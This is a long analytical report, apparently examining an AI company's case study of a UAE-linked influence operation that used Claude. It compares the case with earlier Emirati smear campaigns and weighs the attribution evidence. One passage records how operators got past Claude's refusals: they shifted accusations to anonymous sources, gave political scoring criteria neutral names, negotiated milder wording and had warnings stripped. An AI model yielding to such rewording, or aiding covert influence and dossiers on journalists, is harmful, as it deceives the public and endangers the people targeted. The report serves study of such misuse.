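Anthropic found that the actor also kept detailed personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. It doesn't say how many journalists there were, and the 18 may include them. Anthropic doesn't name any of these people or give their parties, countries or employers. It also doesn't say what the files contained or what the actor meant to do with them.

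As with the files on UN experts, the files on the 18 MEPs could have served different purposes. A lobbyist who wants to approach an MEP will look up her votes, committees and advisers, while someone who wants to discredit her will look for debts, affairs or awkward friends. Anthropic's term for the campaign's files, "target dossiers", sounds hostile but could also describe a lobbyist's research. Anthropic says that the UN experts in the counter-dossiers had criticised the UAE, but says nothing similar about the MEPs, so the actor may have seen some of them as possible allies.

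### Why European lawmakers matter

The 720-member European Parliament has much less say over foreign policy than national governments do. It can't ban the Muslim Brotherhood or add anyone to the EU's terrorist list. But it can pass resolutions that urge governments to act, its members can demand written answers from the European Commission, and the EU needs its consent for most trade agreements. A resolution naming the UAE as the RSF's backer would have no legal force, but it would embarrass the UAE government, which denies the charge.

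A leaked Emirati memo set out a plan to encourage France to take stronger measures against the Brotherhood. According to Middle East Eye's *Confidential UAE memo details plan to push France to act*, the Emirati foreign ministry sent the 13-page document to its Paris embassy in August 2025, and the French news site Mediapart later obtained it. The memo recommended building a network of elected politicians and "discreetly" supplying them with documents for parliamentary inquiries. It also proposed regular briefings for the experts whom French journalists consult, and warned that any involvement that looked intrusive could provoke a backlash.

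Anyone carrying out such a plan in Brussels would need to know which MEPs were sympathetic and which journalists had influence, and personal files would help with both. But nothing connects the memo to Deadshot. The memo is about France, and the measures that Middle East Eye describes are discreet lobbying, without fake accounts or borrowed identities.

### Alp Services and the "Abu Dhabi Secrets"

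The closest known precedent is the work of Alp Services, a private intelligence firm that Mario Brero founded in Geneva in 1989. *Abu Dhabi Secrets*, an investigation by EIC, a group of European news organisations, found that Alp had sent Emirati intelligence the names of more than 1,000 people and 400 organisations in 18 European countries. Alp labelled them all part of the Brotherhood's European network.

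The evidence comes from 78,000 leaked confidential documents that Mediapart obtained and shared with its partners, according to The New Arab's *UAE 'paid Swiss firm' over €5 million*. Philippin and Rouget report in *Leaked data shows extent of UAE's meddling in France* that Brero himself also exposed an Emirati intelligence officer as a client, through papers and photographs he filed in a routine employment case. They identified the officer but call him "Mohammed".

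Brero made his pitch in Abu Dhabi in August 2017, during the Emirati-led blockade of Qatar, a rival Gulf state that supported the Brotherhood. His notes proposed spreading compromising information to make the targets look like "perverts, corrupts or extremists". The UAE paid Alp at least €5.7 million between August 2017 and June 2020. The New Yorker reported both details, and *Alp Services*, a factsheet from the Bridge Initiative, a Georgetown University project on Islamophobia, summarises them.

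As part of the job, Alp's staff researched and wrote reports on people and organisations they considered close to the Brotherhood, and drew large charts for each country linking dozens of names. They presented these to Mohammed at meetings in Abu Dhabi. Between meetings, the two sides wrote to each other only through anonymous accounts on an encrypted email service.

Alp also aimed to publish or influence about a hundred articles a year. It invented a blogger, "Tanya Klein", who posted 15 pieces in Mediapart's section for readers between 2018 and 2020, all hostile to the Brotherhood or Qatar. Mediapart's moderators became suspicious and deleted the posts. By then the French weekly Valeurs Actuelles had quoted Klein in an article attacking the Council of European Muslims. The day after the article appeared, Alp wrote to Mohammed, claiming it as its own work and promising to lobby for a French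 ban on the council.

The magazine's deputy editor told Philippin and Rouget that the reporter had found the blog himself and that the magazine had no contact with Alp. Both accounts could be partly true. The reporter may have come across the fake blogger and quoted her in good faith, as Alp intended, and Alp may then have exaggerated its role to a paying client.

The lists were unreliable for a similar reason, since a firm paid to find a hidden network benefits from finding a large one. Alp's material covered about 200 people and 120 organisations in France. According to Middle East Eye, they included Benoît Hamon, a former Socialist presidential candidate, and the CNRS, the national research agency. The Spanish outlet infoLibre said in a headline, listed on EIC's project page, that Alp made the UAE believe jihadism had replaced the armed separatists of ETA in the Basque Country.

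The campaign also involved politicians and journalists. Alp proposed passing material against Qatar to "friendly politicians". According to other infoLibre headlines, the UAE used far-right MEPs against Qatar, and Alp's detectives investigated a Spanish newspaper's correspondent in Egypt. These examples match the two likely uses of the files that Anthropic found, which were to help recruit allies and to attack critics.

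### The ruin of Hazim Nada's company

Hazim Nada, an American living in Italy, owned Lord Energy, an oil-trading company based in Switzerland. Kirkpatrick (2023) reports in *The Smear Factory* that in the summer of 2017 Nada learned that someone posing as him had obtained his call history from his mobile phone company. A few weeks later an impostor phoned his bank and asked for his account details.

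Alp then spread the claim that Lord Energy was a front for the Brotherhood. The claim was superficially plausible because Nada's father, Youssef, had joined the movement as a teenager in 1947 and later became a major donor and its international emissary. Several banks stopped doing business with the company, and it declared bankruptcy in April 2019, according to The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper at George Washington University. Alp told an Emirati representative that it had bankrupted Lord Energy in less than two years. Alp had an interest in claiming that success, so its statement is better evidence of its aim than of what caused the bankruptcy.

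Nada learned who was responsible from hackers who had taken more than 8,000 documents from Alp's servers. In January 2024 he used the documents to sue for $2.77 billion in a federal court in Washington, according to Dawn's *UAE sued in $2.8bn US lawsuit over ‘dark PR’ disinformation op* (2024). The defendants included the UAE, its president, its national oil company ADNOC, and Alp. The complaint alleged that the president had final approval over the operations and that the UAE and ADNOC saw Lord Energy as a commercial threat. If that is right, the motive was partly commercial as well as hostility to the Brotherhood.

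Nada's lawyers filed an amended complaint on 6 August 2024. The defendants listed in OffshoreAlert's *Hazim Nada et al v. United Arab Emirates et al* (2024) still include the UAE, Alp and Brero, but no longer include the president or ADNOC. The case's progress since then is unclear, and its claims remain allegations.

Another defendant is Lorenzo Vidino, who directs George Washington University's Program on Extremism. In January 2018 he signed a €3,000 contract with Alp to supply leads, rumours and the names of alleged members of Brotherhood organisations. Vidino told Philippin and Rouget that scholars often do such consulting, that he did not know who the final client was and that the fee had not compromised his independence. He later told The New Yorker that he had thought the UAE was the "most realistic client". Farid Hafez, an academic whom the Austrian authorities investigated and later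 cleared, has also sued Vidino and the university. Hafez is seeking $10 million and alleges an organised smear campaign, according to The Intercept (2024).

Alp's lawyers refused to discuss its clients. They said Mediapart seemed to have illegally obtained confidential data, and demanded that it destroy the data and drop the story. In doing so, they came close to conceding that the documents are genuine. The UAE did not reply to Mediapart's questions.

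Governments did little about the revelations. Belgium summoned the Emirati ambassador, Middle East Eye reported. The EU's foreign policy chief told an MEP in August 2023 that national authorities should deal with the matter. Prosecutors in Paris opened an inquiry but closed it without action after police tried several times to reach Brero and failed, according to The Brussels Times' *Investigation into Swiss agency accused of espionage closed*. The closure didn't clear Alp, because investigators never questioned Brero. Switzerland also opened an inquiry, but its outcome is unclear.

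### Influencers, news sites and AI-written books

A more recent network has a message closer to Deadshot's and appears to rely heavily on AI. Jones's *Amjad Taha, Muslim Brotherhood Maxxing and the Emirati Dysinfluencer Factory* examines about ten Emirati commentators who present themselves as independent, praise the UAE and attack the Muslim Brotherhood. Seven opened their X accounts in December 2024 or January 2025. In the group's tweets, "Muslim" was the third most common word, "Sudan" the fifth and "brotherhood" the sixth.

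Five websites that look like news outlets appeared at about the same time. Four were registered on 1 November 2024 and the fifth two weeks earlier. Several of the commentators wrote for these sites or shared their articles. Most of the content was harmless, cheaply produced and apparently AI-generated. Jones argues that this material made the sites look real enough to carry an occasional piece of propaganda.

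His best example is a May 2025 story in one of them, The Washington Eye, claiming that Libya's prime minister had moved $400 million to Turkey. The story's two named authors appear to be invented. The site removed the story after Libyan media denied it, but the post promoting it stayed on X. Once a false claim has been published as an article, it is easy to cite later, even if the article is gone.

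At least eight of the commentators also published books between July and September 2025, all through the same company, AuthorHouse. Jones bought the books and found no bibliographies, a lot of formulaic phrasing and, in one case, the scattered bold type common in chatbot output. He concluded that a language model had probably written them. He also asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about one of the commentators, and the answer included her book, which could make her look like an established writer.

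There is good evidence that these people work together. They have travelled to the same events in London, New York and Washington, and many of their videos show the same studio and props. Google's advertising records show that Crestnux Media, a company run by the pundit Amjad Taha, paid to promote two of the websites in early 2025.

The evidence about AI and about the UAE's role is weaker. Writing style does not reliably show whether a model wrote a text, and anyone can pay AuthorHouse, a self-publishing company, to publish their work. Jones could not establish who funds the travel, the studio or the websites, and he does not assume that everyone in the group takes money or instructions. Some articles on the sites, including pieces about Sudan, did not support the UAE's position.

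No known source ties this network to GTG-84002. Jones wrote in December 2025, about nine months before Anthropic's disclosure, so he could not have looked for a connection. The commentators are also real people who appear in public, while the "inauthentic influencer" accounts Anthropic described may have used invented identities.

### How the cases compare

| | Alp Services (2017–2020) | Influencer network (from late 2024) | GTG-84002 (disclosed 2026) |
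|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Alleged Brotherhood circles in Europe; Qatar and its lobbyists | The Brotherhood; Sudan's army; Muslim organisations in the West | The Brotherhood; UN experts; MEPs and journalists |
| False independence | An invented blogger and planted articles | News-like sites with undisclosed backers | Inauthentic accounts, a front NGO and ghost-written testimony |
| Files on people | More than 1,000 names, with charts for each country | None reported | Personal files on MEPs, journalists and UN experts |
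| Labour | A firm's staff, plus outside researchers and writers | About ten commentators, with editors, writers and apparent AI text | One person using Claude, plus two intended speakers |
| Known cost | At least €5.7 million | Unknown | Unknown |

Alp's work and GTG-84002 have the most in common. Both researched individuals, ran publicity under false names, and prepared documents for Emirati officials. The main additions in 2026 were a focus on Sudan and the UN. The war in Sudan, which brought the UAE new critics, began almost three years after the last payment to Alp in the leaked records.

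The difference in labour is large, but the savings are hard to measure. Alp charged about €2 million a year, far more than access to Claude would have cost. But that money also paid for things a language model can't supply, such as personal contacts and people willing to impersonate Nada on the phone. Besides Claude, Deadshot's operator had to pay for the account network.

Using a model doesn't necessarily make such lists reliable either. Alp had a commercial reason to exaggerate how many people were tied to the Brotherhood. Claude had no such incentive, but the doctrine file could easily have led it to treat thin evidence of membership as strong. Outsiders would need to see the files to tell whether this happened.

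The methods alone are weak evidence of who was responsible, because many governments and political groups use them. For example, the same Anthropic report says that an operation it linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK collected data from more than 500 social media channels and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The targets are stronger evidence. Saudi Arabia and Egypt are also hostile to the Brotherhood, but few sponsors other than the UAE would have much reason to compile files on UN experts because they had criticised the UAE.

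The Alp documents are also evidence that Emirati intelligence has paid outsiders for covert work against the same movement. This history makes Anthropic's attribution more plausible but doesn't prove it. Newspapers across Europe had described Alp's methods in detail by 2023, so a rival who wanted to embarrass the UAE could have copied them, as could a freelancer who hoped to win the same kind of contract.

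Alp's history also suggests that a campaign of this kind doesn't have to start with an order from Abu Dhabi. According to Nada's lawsuit, Alp made the first approach to the UAE in 2017. It later suggested new targets, offering to investigate a French lobbyist for Qatar and her husband, among others. Deadshot's operator could likewise have proposed some of the work to the officials named in the doctrine file, then sought approval and payment.

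## How did Anthropic tie the operation to UAE officials, and how strong is the case?

Anthropic has published only part of the evidence for linking the operation to UAE government officials. The case study contains four findings that bear directly on attribution, the question of who carried out or directed the campaign:

- The doctrine file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work.
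- The actor prepared several finished documents for direct delivery to such officials.
- The actor funded the social media network that amplified the content.
- Internal reporting called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset".

The actor also told Claude to keep the UAE out of the UN speeches and compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the country. These choices show that the campaign served the UAE's interests, but they are weaker evidence that UAE officials ran it.

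Anthropic probably has more evidence than this. It writes that its investigation linked the operation to officials and that the doctrine file "also" named officials as recipients, which suggests that the link is partly based on other evidence. An AI company usually knows an account's email address, how its owner pays and which internet addresses they connect from. In one of the Iranian cases, Anthropic says it used "account telemetry", technical data of this kind, to connect an operation to an official.

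Two of the four published findings are weaker than they appear. Anthropic says the actor funded the network, but not where the actor got the money. It treats the remark about independence as an admission of state direction, but the words it quotes don't mention a state. Anthropic also doesn't say who wrote or read the internal reporting. The actor had Claude write many official-looking documents, so Claude may have written this reporting too. If so, "greatest strategic asset" could be a model's stock phrase that the actor never thought much about.

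### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic does not give the actor's name, nationality, location or employer. It does not name the officials, or say how many there were or where in the government they worked. It has published no payment records, login data or account names. Seven of the nine influence cases come with a table of the outlets involved or of indicators, such as web domains and account handles, but the UAE and Kenyan cases do not.

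Anthropic also cites no outside confirmation. It says each influence case explains who else contributed to the investigation, but this one mentions nobody. Al-Monitor and Sergie both presented the UAE link as Anthropic's finding.

Anthropic gives no reason for these omissions. In its chapter on biology, it explains that it withheld names because exposure could harm the people involved, who were working scientists. The same concern could apply to the two people who were meant to speak at the UN, but it is a less convincing reason to protect senior officials. The company may have wanted to avoid legal trouble or keep its detection methods secret. It may also not know who the actor was, which it admits in the Kenyan case but neither confirms nor denies here.

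### What "high confidence" means

Intelligence agencies use "high confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. It generally means analysts have good information, ideally from several independent sources, and have made few assumptions. It doesn't mean they are certain. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors later found no stockpiles.

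Anthropic's report uses the terms low, medium and high confidence without defining them, so readers have to infer their meaning from its examples. Some high-confidence findings come with evidence that outsiders can check. For example, Anthropic had high confidence that Russian state media had published material written with Claude, and it found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly. Anthropic shows no such match in the UAE case.

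In the UAE case, Anthropic gives a single confidence rating, for a link to officials. That link would exist if officials ran the operation, hired someone to run it or had some looser connection to it, so it is easier to be confident about than a more specific claim. In a case about a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, Anthropic rated two claims separately. It had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor and not part of the state.

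### Directing, paying and receiving

Anthropic's heading, "UAE-directed", makes a more specific claim than the text beneath it. Directing an operation means setting its aims or approving its tasks. An official could pay for an operation but leave those decisions to a contractor, or receive its results without having asked for them.

The published evidence mostly concerns whether UAE officials received the operation's work, and on that point it shows only what the actor intended. The doctrine file named the officials as recipients, so they may well have been among the intended audiences for the target dossiers. Anthropic says it cannot confirm that any of the dossiers reached their intended audiences.

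There is less evidence that the UAE paid for or directed the operation. Anthropic traces money from the actor to the account network, but not from the UAE to the actor. It quotes no instruction from an official and describes no process for officials to approve the work. It calls the front NGO's reports "state-authored" and the network "state-directed", but doesn't explain how it knows.

Anthropic published stronger evidence of direction in other cases. It found signs that two Iranian surveillance units had responded to tasks set by senior government officials. In the operation it linked to the exiled Iranian group MEK, it saw a committee approving content, repeated references to a contract, and notes about the group's leadership. Even in that case, it said that tasks were likely assigned centrally and that it could not verify the extent of central control. By that standard, "UAE-directed"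 is too strong for the evidence in the case study, although unpublished evidence might justify it.

### Who could the operator have been?

The actor could have been an Emirati official acting on orders, a contractor working for the UAE, a freelancer hoping to win Emirati patrons, or an impostor trying to frame the UAE. The table compares each explanation with the published evidence.

| Evidence | Official on orders | Hired contractor | Hopeful freelancer | Impostor |
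|---|---|---|---|---|
| File names officials as recipients | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits; very easy to fake |
| Documents ready for delivery to officials | Fits | Fits | Fits, as samples of work | Fits, but takes more effort |
| Actor funds about 300 accounts | Fits | Fits, with a client's money | Plausible if the accounts were cheap | Unlikely without a rich backer |
| Internal reporting on the network | Fits | Fits | Plausible as part of a pitch | Possible, but adds little to the plot |
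| UAE left out of UN speeches | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly, since it hides the supposed culprit |

None of this evidence distinguishes an official from a contractor, since either would write for senior officials, spend someone else's money and report on the results. The UAE has reportedly hired a contractor for covert work before, as the Bridge Initiative recounts in its factsheet on Alp Services. Anthropic notes that hiring a firm makes it easier for the client to deny involvement. Its report describes a similar arrangement in Mali, where a Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, built a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. But people working within Iranian state bodies appear to have used Claude for influence operations, so governments don't always outsource this work.

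A contractor's account might well contain invoices, contracts or sales brochures. Anthropic mentions none, although it found brochures and draft tenders in a Chinese case. This is slight evidence that the user was an official rather than a contractor, but only if Anthropic would have reported such papers.

A freelancer working without a client would explain the first two findings well, since anyone can type the names of powerful people into a file and prepare documents in the hope of sending them. The money is harder to explain, and how much harder depends on what the accounts were. A freelancer could perhaps afford 300 fake accounts bought in bulk, but paying 300 real influencers would be a serious expense. Anthropic doesn't give the sum. The internal reporting also suggests that someone expected to read it.

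An impostor could easily have planted the officials' names, so the names alone prove little. But the operation would be a strange way to frame the UAE. It hid the Emirati connection from the public, so the framing would have worked only if Anthropic caught the account, believed the file and published what it found. Leaking a forged memo to a journalist would be much simpler. The impostor would also have had to keep pretending for hundreds of sessions and, if Anthropic checked payments and logins, fake those too. A rival intelligence service might manage this, but nothing in the case study suggests that one did. Anthropic doesn't discuss the possibility that the UAE was framed.

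Evidence from the officials themselves, such as an instruction, a payment or a draft returned with comments, would be much more useful. A freelancer who had not yet found a patron would have none of these, and an impostor would struggle to fake them. The phrase "state-authored" could be important because, if officials wrote the front NGO's reports, the actor must have been working with them, directly or through someone else. But Anthropic may only have meant that the reports served a state.

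On the published evidence, an official or a contractor is more likely than a freelancer, and an impostor is unlikely. There is no good basis for choosing between an official and a contractor.

### Attributions in the same report

In the UAE case, Anthropic identified a government but not the person or firm that did the work. In the Malaysian case, it traced the election-manipulation platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it, and published web domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts that others can examine. Anthropic didn't say who was paying the company, even though one request sought a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account.

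The Central African case has better outside support than the UAE case, for which readers have only Anthropic's own investigation. All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, tipped off Anthropic about the Central African network and independently confirmed the identities of people in it. Anthropic then linked the operator to Politology, the influence branch of the Russian mercenary group Wagner and its successor, Africa Corps.

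Anthropic was more cautious in the case of Uyghurs in Syria. A Chinese-speaking actor used Claude to find and approach people who might inform on Uyghur military units. The actor's interests matched those of Chinese state security. The actor also looked for targets who could be pressured through relatives in Xinjiang, which Anthropic said works only with help from security services inside China. Anthropic called the operation aligned with the Chinese government, but had only low confidence that the actor was a contractor for state security rather than a state security body acting directly.

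The published evidence about the UAE actor's employer is no better than that. Either Anthropic has more evidence about the UAE than it has published, or its high confidence applies only to the broader claim that some link to officials existed, or both.

Anthropic also doesn't seem to blame a government merely because a campaign helps it. The French advertising agency changed its political line to suit whoever was paying. Its 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo typically supported that country's government, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed the work. Similarly, it found no proof that the Awami League had directed or funded the fake-news operation in Bangladesh that promoted the party.

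Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited for hundreds of fake political personas* describes an earlier case that Anthropic investigated, in which an influence-for-hire service ran more than 100 personas for clients. Their messages supported or undermined the interests of several countries, including the UAE. The activity resembled state-sponsored campaigns, but the investigation found no affiliation with a state. That Anthropic didn't attribute this campaign to a state despite the resemblance makes it more likely that it had good evidence when it linked GTG-84002 to officials.

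### How far can readers trust Anthropic?

Anthropic could read the doctrine file and the actor's requests, so it had a better view of the planning than almost anyone outside the operation. Claude's records are excellent evidence of what the actor wrote, but much weaker evidence of who had asked for it, because they can't show a meeting in Abu Dhabi, a phone call or a bank transfer between an official and the actor.

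Anthropic was also reporting on the misuse of its own product. It has reasons to overstate a government's role. A state-backed plot attracts more attention than a freelancer's project, makes the investigators who caught it look more impressive, and supports Anthropic's political position that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Anthropic also has reason to play down how much Claude helped and how long the actor went unnoticed. Both are hard to judge because Anthropic didn't say when the operation started or whether Claude refused any requests.

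The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* reports that MGX, an AI investment fund controlled by Abu Dhabi's royal family, joined two of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2026. The first raised $30 billion in February, and the second raised $65 billion in May and valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The Intercept judges that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited. The fund's chair is also Abu Dhabi's national security and intelligence chief, but there is no public evidence that the chair or MGX had any part in GTG-84002.

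MGX may also be a customer. The Intercept found internet records indicating that MGX and its co-founder G42, an Emirati AI company, had set up their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. Anthropic declined to comment for the article.

In a 2025 memo that Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that Gulf investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company, but argued that access to the capital would be a very large benefit.

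This interest would tend to make Anthropic say less about the UAE or soften its claims. The company still published the case and put "UAE-directed" in the heading, which makes the accusation somewhat more credible. The investment could help explain why Anthropic didn't name the officials or their agency, but there is no evidence that it does, and Anthropic also withheld names in cases unrelated to the Gulf.

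Anthropic might also have had something to gain from criticising the UAE. The Intercept had accused it of a double standard for condemning authoritarian governments while taking money from one, and the case study helps answer that charge. Anthropic should have mentioned MGX in the case study so readers could take the connection into account.

### Criticism of company threat reports

Critics have faulted Anthropic before for making accusations without showing enough evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation in which human hackers chose the targets and Claude did most of the work of breaking in. Anthropic attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-backed group, and China denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. Analysts complained that Anthropic had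 released no technical evidence that would let others check its account.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, also accused the people behind the research on X of using dubious studies to scare the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. That motive would give Anthropic a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI misuse in general, but it has little bearing on whether the company would blame the UAE.

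The complaint about evidence applies strongly to GTG-84002. Anthropic does not seem to have answered it directly, but its September 2026 report partly addresses it. The company published indicators for many cases and says it shared others, including those from the UAE case, with industry partners, who may be able to check some of its findings in private.

There are also good reasons to hold some evidence back. Operators can use published indicators to work out which accounts to abandon, and naming the two intended UN speakers could put them in danger. But Anthropic published a lot of detail about the Malaysian platform, so it could probably have said more about the UAE-linked operation without exposing the speakers.

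Outsiders can test a company's claims much more easily when it names the organisations involved. Once OpenAI had named the International Burke Institute, outsiders such as Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, could check the institute's list of experts. The Swiss and Sudanese organisations whose identities the UAE-linked actor used could provide similar evidence, but the public doesn't know who they are.

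The best public lead is the set of matching graphics that accounts posted on X on 4 June 2026. Researchers could use these posts to look for the rest of the network. X may also have data on who controlled the accounts, which could confirm that one operator ran them but wouldn't necessarily show who was paying.

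## How was the operation stopped, and how far had it spread?

Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations and banned the actor from Claude. It then used the actor's behaviour to build tools to detect and block related activity, and shared indicators with other companies. Only two of the nine influence cases in its report began with an outside tip. All Eyes On Wagner alerted Anthropic to the Central African network, and OpenAI alerted it to suspicious activity in Kenya.

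Anthropic is unclear about how many Claude accounts the actor had. It first writes that it removed "an account" used by a single actor, and later that it banned "the accounts". The actor may have had several, like the Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29. But the sentence about banning "the accounts" also appears word for word in the case study on the Iranian exile group MEK, so it may be standard wording.

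Anthropic gave no date for the ban, but the actor was writing speeches for the UN session in June 2026, so it was probably still using Claude that spring. The June posts on X don't narrow down the date, because accounts can post material long after it was written.

### What the ban left in place

Anthropic can see operations while they are still drafting content, so it can intervene before a social media company would notice anything, but it can only cut off their access to Claude.

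Banning the actor did not directly affect the 300 or so social media accounts, the front NGO or the documents Claude had already written. The actor presumably kept the doctrine file too. Deadshot ran on the actor's private platform, so connecting the same instructions to another company's model may have taken little work. Nobody can ban users from open-source models that they run on their own computers, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, which summarises a 2023 study, warned that propagandists shut out of the best models would probably turn to open-source ones.

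The Kenyan case suggests that operators also move between companies. OpenAI's tip concerned "recidivist activity", meaning someone had returned to its services after a ban. Anthropic investigated the tip and found an operator using Claude. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again with new accounts.

The doctrine file could help Anthropic recognize the UAE-linked actor if it returns. The same text appeared in hundreds of sessions, so a new account that loaded it would be easy to spot. The actor could avoid this by rewriting the file, although habits such as its mix of tasks would be harder to change. Anthropic has not said which signs its tools detect.

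### Did social media companies remove the network?

No platform appears to have announced removing the network. X, where accounts posted the graphics about Sudanese Islamists, sometimes announces such removals. In August 2026 it reported taking down Chinese accounts that posted against American data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

X sometimes suspends accounts without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that the UAE-linked accounts are still active. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* describes one such case, in which X suspended a pro-China network after inquiries from the news site Crikey. The network included 27 hijacked Australian accounts.

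Platforms may not act on the indicators they receive. In 2024, eleven organisations identified 1,366 X accounts that had posted for a campaign probably linked to Doppelganger, a Russian disinformation network. X had suspended about half of them by the time the group published its findings that September, according to Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices*. The researcher Renée DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X had largely stopped sharing information with other companies by early 2024. She adds that accounts Meta had identified as part of a Chinese network stayed active on X.

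DiResta thought some of that network looked like one OpenAI had already exposed. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that wrote posts as invented Americans. If DiResta is right about the overlap, losing ChatGPT did not stop that network from posting.

Twitter (now X) was more open about an earlier Emirati case. In September 2019 it announced that it had removed 4,248 accounts that operated solely from the UAE (Jones, 2019, *Saudi, UAE Twitter takedowns won’t curb rampant disinformation on Arab Twitter*). In those years it also gave researchers data on many of the influence networks it removed. Without account names from Anthropic, outsiders can't check what happened to most of the GTG-84002 network.

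### Why did the work run for hundreds of sessions?

Hundreds of sessions do not necessarily take long. Someone who opened 20 a day would reach 300 in 15 days.

Anthropic may also have delayed the ban to gather evidence, though there is no evidence that it did. Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations since 2014, writes in an essay in Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022) that it can be better to keep watching a small operation until investigators are confident who is behind it.

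Claude can act sooner than an investigator by refusing a request. But in the cases where Anthropic reports refusals, the actors usually found a way to continue. When Claude refused to name real people as militants in the Central African Republic, the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead. The same operator had Claude score radio staff partly on their politics. When Claude objected, the operator gave the political criteria neutral names and carried on. In the Malaysian case, Claude objected to language that explicitly evoked a psychological operation, and the actor negotiated milder wording. A user working for Russian state media told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified.

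Those requests had something wrong in the text itself, such as an unsupported accusation. Advocacy is harder to judge because every sentence could be true and the text would still be deceptive if it hid its real author. In a hypothetical case, an influence operation and a real Sudanese activist might ask for exactly the same speech condemning the Sudanese army for a drone strike on a market.

Claude can't check who will read a speech aloud or whether an organisation has agreed to put its name to it. Ghost-writing is normal, and many activists need help drafting in English. Refusing to write speeches for other people would hurt genuine campaigners, probably more than it would hurt a government that could hire a speechwriter.

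But Claude may have had more evidence of a hidden sponsor than the wording of the speeches. The officials named in the doctrine file, the order to leave out the UAE and the request for testimony from a Sudanese group were together strong signs of one. The actor may have spread these signs across separate sessions or claimed to have the group's permission, so only the prompts would show how much of this information Claude had.

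Anthropic's rules clearly covered other parts of the operation. In a separate case involving a surveillance company, Anthropic cites Usage Policy bans on building dossiers on "activists, journalists, and political dissidents" and on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, such as running networks of fake accounts. The UAE-linked actor's files on journalists and its account network fall under those bans. Its files on members of the European Parliament may not, since they could have been ordinary lobbying research. The case study on GTG-84002 doesn't say which rules the actor broke.

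### How the Breakout Scale works

Anthropic used the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in 2020, to estimate how far each operation had spread. The scale measures an operation's potential impact by the number of platforms where its material appears and the number of communities that see it. In a later essay, Nimmo defined a community as a group of like-minded people who get content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper.

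The original paper, Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, sets out six categories:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform. An example is a group of automated accounts that repost only each other.
2. It either appears on several platforms but stays in one community, or reaches several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities.
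4. It leaves social media and the mainstream press amplifies it. Nimmo's 2022 essay specifies uncritical reporting, such as a news story that quotes a fake account as if it were a real person.
5. A celebrity, a political candidate or another prominent person amplifies it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. The 2022 essay also counts a credible risk of a direct effect on events, law, policy or diplomacy.

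A long campaign can move up and down the scale, so Nimmo recommends rating each episode separately. His essay gives the example of Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation that usually stayed in Category Two because its accounts mostly amplified each other. It jumped to Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister shared one of its videos with 1.7 million followers.

### Does the UAE case belong in Category Three?

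Anthropic put GTG-84002 in Category Three because it was active on several social media platforms. Category Two fits Anthropic's evidence better, because Nimmo's definition of Category Three also requires the material to reach several communities. Anthropic names no audience, gives no engagement figures and shows posts only from X.

Category Three could still be right if the roughly 300 "inauthentic influencers" were real people paid to post, because they would have had their own followers, perhaps in different countries and languages. Invented accounts that mostly followed each other would not have reached separate communities, however many there were.

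The Malaysian operation also used several platforms, but Anthropic put it in Category Two because there was no evidence that it had reached authentic communities. That follows Nimmo's definition and matches OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), which describes Category Two as activity on several platforms that doesn't break out to authentic audiences. If Anthropic had applied the same test to the UAE operation, it would have needed evidence of an outside audience to rate it higher.

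| Case | Anthropic's rating | Anthropic's reason | Fit with Nimmo's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Four | Daily FM radio, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Fits, mainly because other news outlets carried the material |
| French advertising agency | Two | Its own websites and matching X accounts | Fits |
| Malaysia | Two | Several platforms, no breakout | Fits |
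| Russian state media | None stated | None | Hard to place, because media outlets were the starting point |
| Iranian propaganda bodies | Three | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Fits only if the channels reached separate communities |
| Bangladesh | Three | Matching videos on several channels and platforms | Doubtful, with no evidence of a wider audience |
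| MEK | Two | Several platforms, through its own media and accounts | Fits |
| Kenya | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | Fits |
| UAE | Three | Several social media platforms | Second half of the definition not shown |

The Bangladeshi case has the same problem as the UAE one. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels and chose Category Three, even though it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond those accounts. In both cases it seems to have given more weight to the number of platforms than to the audience.

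Anthropic also writes that a higher rating for the UAE case would need evidence of "broad public attention or policy impact". Nimmo's test for Category Four is easier to meet, since a single mainstream article that quoted the front NGO's reports in good faith could be enough. Outsiders can't look for such an article while the NGO remains unnamed.

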